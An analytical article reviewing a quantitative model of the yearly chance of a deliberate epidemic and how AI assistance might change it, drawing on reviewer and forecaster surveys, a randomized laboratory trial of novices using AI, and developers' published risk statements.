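Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the draft in March and April 2025. Righetti recruited experts he could reach and tried to find people whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its earlier survey, and Righetti didn't know their views. He asked each reviewer to spend about five hours and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

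The reviewers gave quick estimates near the start. They then read the evidence for each input and entered their estimates of its 5th and 95th percentiles into an interactive version of the model. After seeing what their inputs implied, they could give a different final answer, then revise it after reading a summary of everyone's estimates and reasons.

| | Chance per year, baseline | Chance per year, main AI scenario | Deaths per year, baseline | Deaths per year, main AI scenario |
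|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% [0.02% to 1.4%] | 1.05% [0.15% to 12.75%] | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% [0.01% to 1%] | 0.6% [0.1% to 3.3%] | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Six experts | 0.2% [0.01% to 1%] | 0.6% [0.08% to 4.3%] | 5,000 | 7,000 |

Each bracket runs from the median of the reviewers' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles, which can hide disagreement. If three reviewers gave ranges of 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.05% to 0.5%, and 1% to 10%, the bracket would be 0.05% to 0.5%, although their answers span a factor of 10,000. For several inputs, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap at all.

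The columns also aren't fully consistent. With AI, the experts' median probability triples, but their median death toll rises by only 40%. This can happen because each median may come from a different expert.

The group expected AI to raise the risk, though by less than Righetti did. One reviewer decided against raising the attempt rate because it seemed too speculative. Without a higher attempt rate, Righetti's model gives 0.68%, close to the reviewers' 0.6%. But the experts also expected only 350,000 capable people in this scenario, about a third of his number, so the attempt rate may not explain the difference.

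People who have just seen someone else's estimate tend to stay near it, an effect called anchoring. Righetti acknowledges that he accepted this risk to give reviewers more information. Comparing the quick estimates with the final answers would partly check for anchoring by showing how far his evidence moved people. For the baseline, the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues is a better test, because its respondents had not seen his estimates. Their median of 0.3% also covers accidents and other kinds of attacker, so it agrees with his 0.15% only roughly.

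### Forecasts of AI's effect

In the same survey, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

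If we take the experts literally, their estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. When the institute surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, their median answer to a similar question was still 0.3%. The two groups differed, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind, but a single test result evidently did not persuade the later group that the risk had risen fivefold. People may overstate how much a hypothetical result would change their views, or the later group may have doubted that a written test measures practical help.

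The experts in the first survey expected safeguards to work well. If AI enabled half of non-experts to rebuild an influenza virus, their median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. That would remove about 90% of the added risk. The United States had no such legal requirement in February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

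### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, directly tested whether AI gives novices practical help in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that stand in for parts of rebuilding a virus.

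Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The result is evidence against a 10-point gain from those models on those tasks, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

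Other measures were more favorable to AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a model that pooled all the tasks, people with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is only suggestive.

AI helped much more with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't always recognise a wrong answer, and that a demonstration may teach manual skills better than text does.

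We can't put the trial's success rates directly into Righetti's model. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work, while his scenario allows three months. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. It also paid people to attend, and 84% of them came to nearly every session, whereas Righetti expects two-thirds of the plotters who put in one month of work to give up before the third month.

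The models in the trial are now well over a year old. After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress before, as they did with the virology test, and novices may also get better at using AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that trials like this could underestimate what a model can do once people have learned to use it and built tools around it.

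The trial also left out specialists, who account for most of the baseline risk. In Righetti's model, doubling the laboratory success rate of people with doctorates, while changing nothing else, raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.27%. The success rate of science graduates would have to rise by nearly four percentage points to have the same effect. METR considers trials with experts essential but harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

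After its forecasters learned the result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them again about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median in that case was 0.7%, a little over twice the original 0.3%.

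Righetti's model is much more sensitive, since a 10-point gain comes with a sevenfold rise in risk. Part of the reason is that the forecasters' question included laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which novices' skills hardly affect. If lone actors make up a share *x* of the total risk and AI multiplies their part by seven, the total grows by a factor of

1 + 6*x*

This equals the forecasters' 2.3 when *x* is 22%, so the two estimates are compatible if the forecasters attributed about a fifth of the risk to lone actors.

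### Which historical figures would shift

AI could make several of the older figures out of date, including those that depend on how long the work takes. If AI cut a one-year project to six months, the share of people who persevere long enough would double from 8% to 16% by Righetti's figures. The share who avoid arrest would double from 33% to 67% by the figures derived earlier from Kaplan's data. Together, these changes would make success four times as likely. Righetti's higher estimate of laboratory success may already include the first gain, but he left his estimate of operational success unchanged, so it omits the second.

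There is little evidence of such a large saving so far. In Active Site's trial, the AI group succeeded at one task about six days sooner, with no clear difference on the others. The two groups reported similar frustration, which gives no reason to think AI users would keep trying for longer.

AI could increase or reduce leakage. Some plotters who would have told nobody may describe their plans to a chatbot, and its provider may notice. Others may ask a chatbot instead of a colleague who would have become suspicious. Suppose that 26 of 100 plotters disclose specific plans to other people, and half of them, 13, get caught. Then suppose ten of the 26 confide in a chatbot instead, as do 30 who would have kept quiet. Eight of the remaining 16 still get caught through other people. To keep the total from falling below 13, the provider's reports must lead to the arrest of at least five of the 40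 chatbot users, or one in eight.

False alarms make one in eight harder to achieve. Righetti's scenario implies about five serious attempts a year worldwide. If a provider has 100 million users and its filter flags one in 100,000, it has 1,000 people to look into, and at most five are serious plotters. Most of the others would probably be students, scientists or novelists. Also, providers can monitor only the models they run.

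The attempt rate matters most. Righetti assumes that doctorate-holders make attempts at ten times the rate of science graduates, partly because they are more likely to succeed. In his scenario, AI raises graduates' chance of success in the laboratory to 11%, over half that of doctorate-holders today. By his own argument, the graduates' attempt rate should then rise well towards the doctorate-holders' 0.3 per million, but he raises it only to 0.06. At 0.15, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 2.2%, and at 0.3 it would be 3.9%.

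We don't yet know whether AI has made anyone more likely to attempt an attack. Righetti notes that some people with extreme ideologies that could motivate an epidemic have experimented with AI, and cites an article on the Palm Springs bombing. Such a case shows that violent people use these tools, but not that the tools made an attack possible. If half of all adults use chatbots, we should expect chatbot use in about half of all plots, even if the chatbots contribute nothing. A useful record would include what the plotter asked, what the model answered, and whether the plotter could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

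### Difficulty or motive

How much AI changes the risk depends on why attacks have been so rare. If most people who wanted to start an epidemic couldn't, AI removes part of what stopped them. If hardly anyone wanted to, making it easier may change little.

The lack of attacks limits only the number of capable people multiplied by how often they attack, so we can't infer either one from it alone. If about 100,000 people had been capable for the past 30 years, the rule of three would put their attack rate at no more than about one per million people per year. If only 1,000 had been capable, the limit would be 100 per million. If AI then made a million people capable, the first limit would allow up to one attack a year and the second up to 100. The true rates could be far lower, but the lack of attacks is less reassuring if very few people were capable of one.

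Specialists disagree about how many people have the skills and access. Olvera reports that one specialist estimated there were 6,000 to 10,000 such people at American universities, while another estimated 40 to 70.

The best evidence that a lack of motive has limited biological attacks is that so many trained people have never attempted one. Transformer reports that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that people with the skills to use a biological weapon don't necessarily want to. Olvera adds that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so a biological weapon may look no more attractive than before.

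Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that the danger comes from malicious people who would never have acquired expert ability themselves but could get it from AI. He fears that there are many of them. This is a good reason not to assume that everyone else would be as restrained as biologists, who are a selected group with years of training and a lot to lose. But Amodei doesn't say how many malicious people there are, and his argument depends on that number.

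Difficulty and motive are also hard to separate. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda was at first sceptical of the plan for the September 2001 attacks because of "its scale and complexity". Someone may want to cause mass death enough to spend a month on it but not a year. AI could turn that person into an attacker by shortening the work, even if their motive stayed the same, and a model with a fixed attempt rate would not account for this.

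Future records could help show whether AI has increased the number of attempts. Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide in the baseline and 5.2 with AI. If a third became public, there would be about four known attempts over five years at the lower rate and nine at the higher one. That difference would be suggestive, but it could easily be due to chance.

### What developers do with the numbers

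AI developers mostly describe what their models can do, without giving a probability of attack. Transformer reports that OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with extra protections in early 2026 and said it was unsure how test results translated into real-world help. It also said it had limited understanding of who the attackers might be, partly because governments restrict the information. Historical base rates are meant to help turn test results into estimates of risk, but Righetti found few attempts to make such estimates.

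Righetti concludes that both AI scenarios meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes thousands of deaths. But his baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year arguably meets it too, so meeting the definition doesn't show that AI made the harm severe. The increase in expected deaths is more useful for a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life.

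The absolute size of that increase depends on the baseline. If all the attempt rates are ten times too high, AI still multiplies the risk by seven, but it adds about 1,200 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. Preventing those deaths would still be worth about $10 billion a year on the same valuation.

Better evidence is cheap compared with these sums. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but it took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR therefore recommends a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because safeguards take months to develop. Waiting for the next trial makes sense only if the company can tighten its safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.
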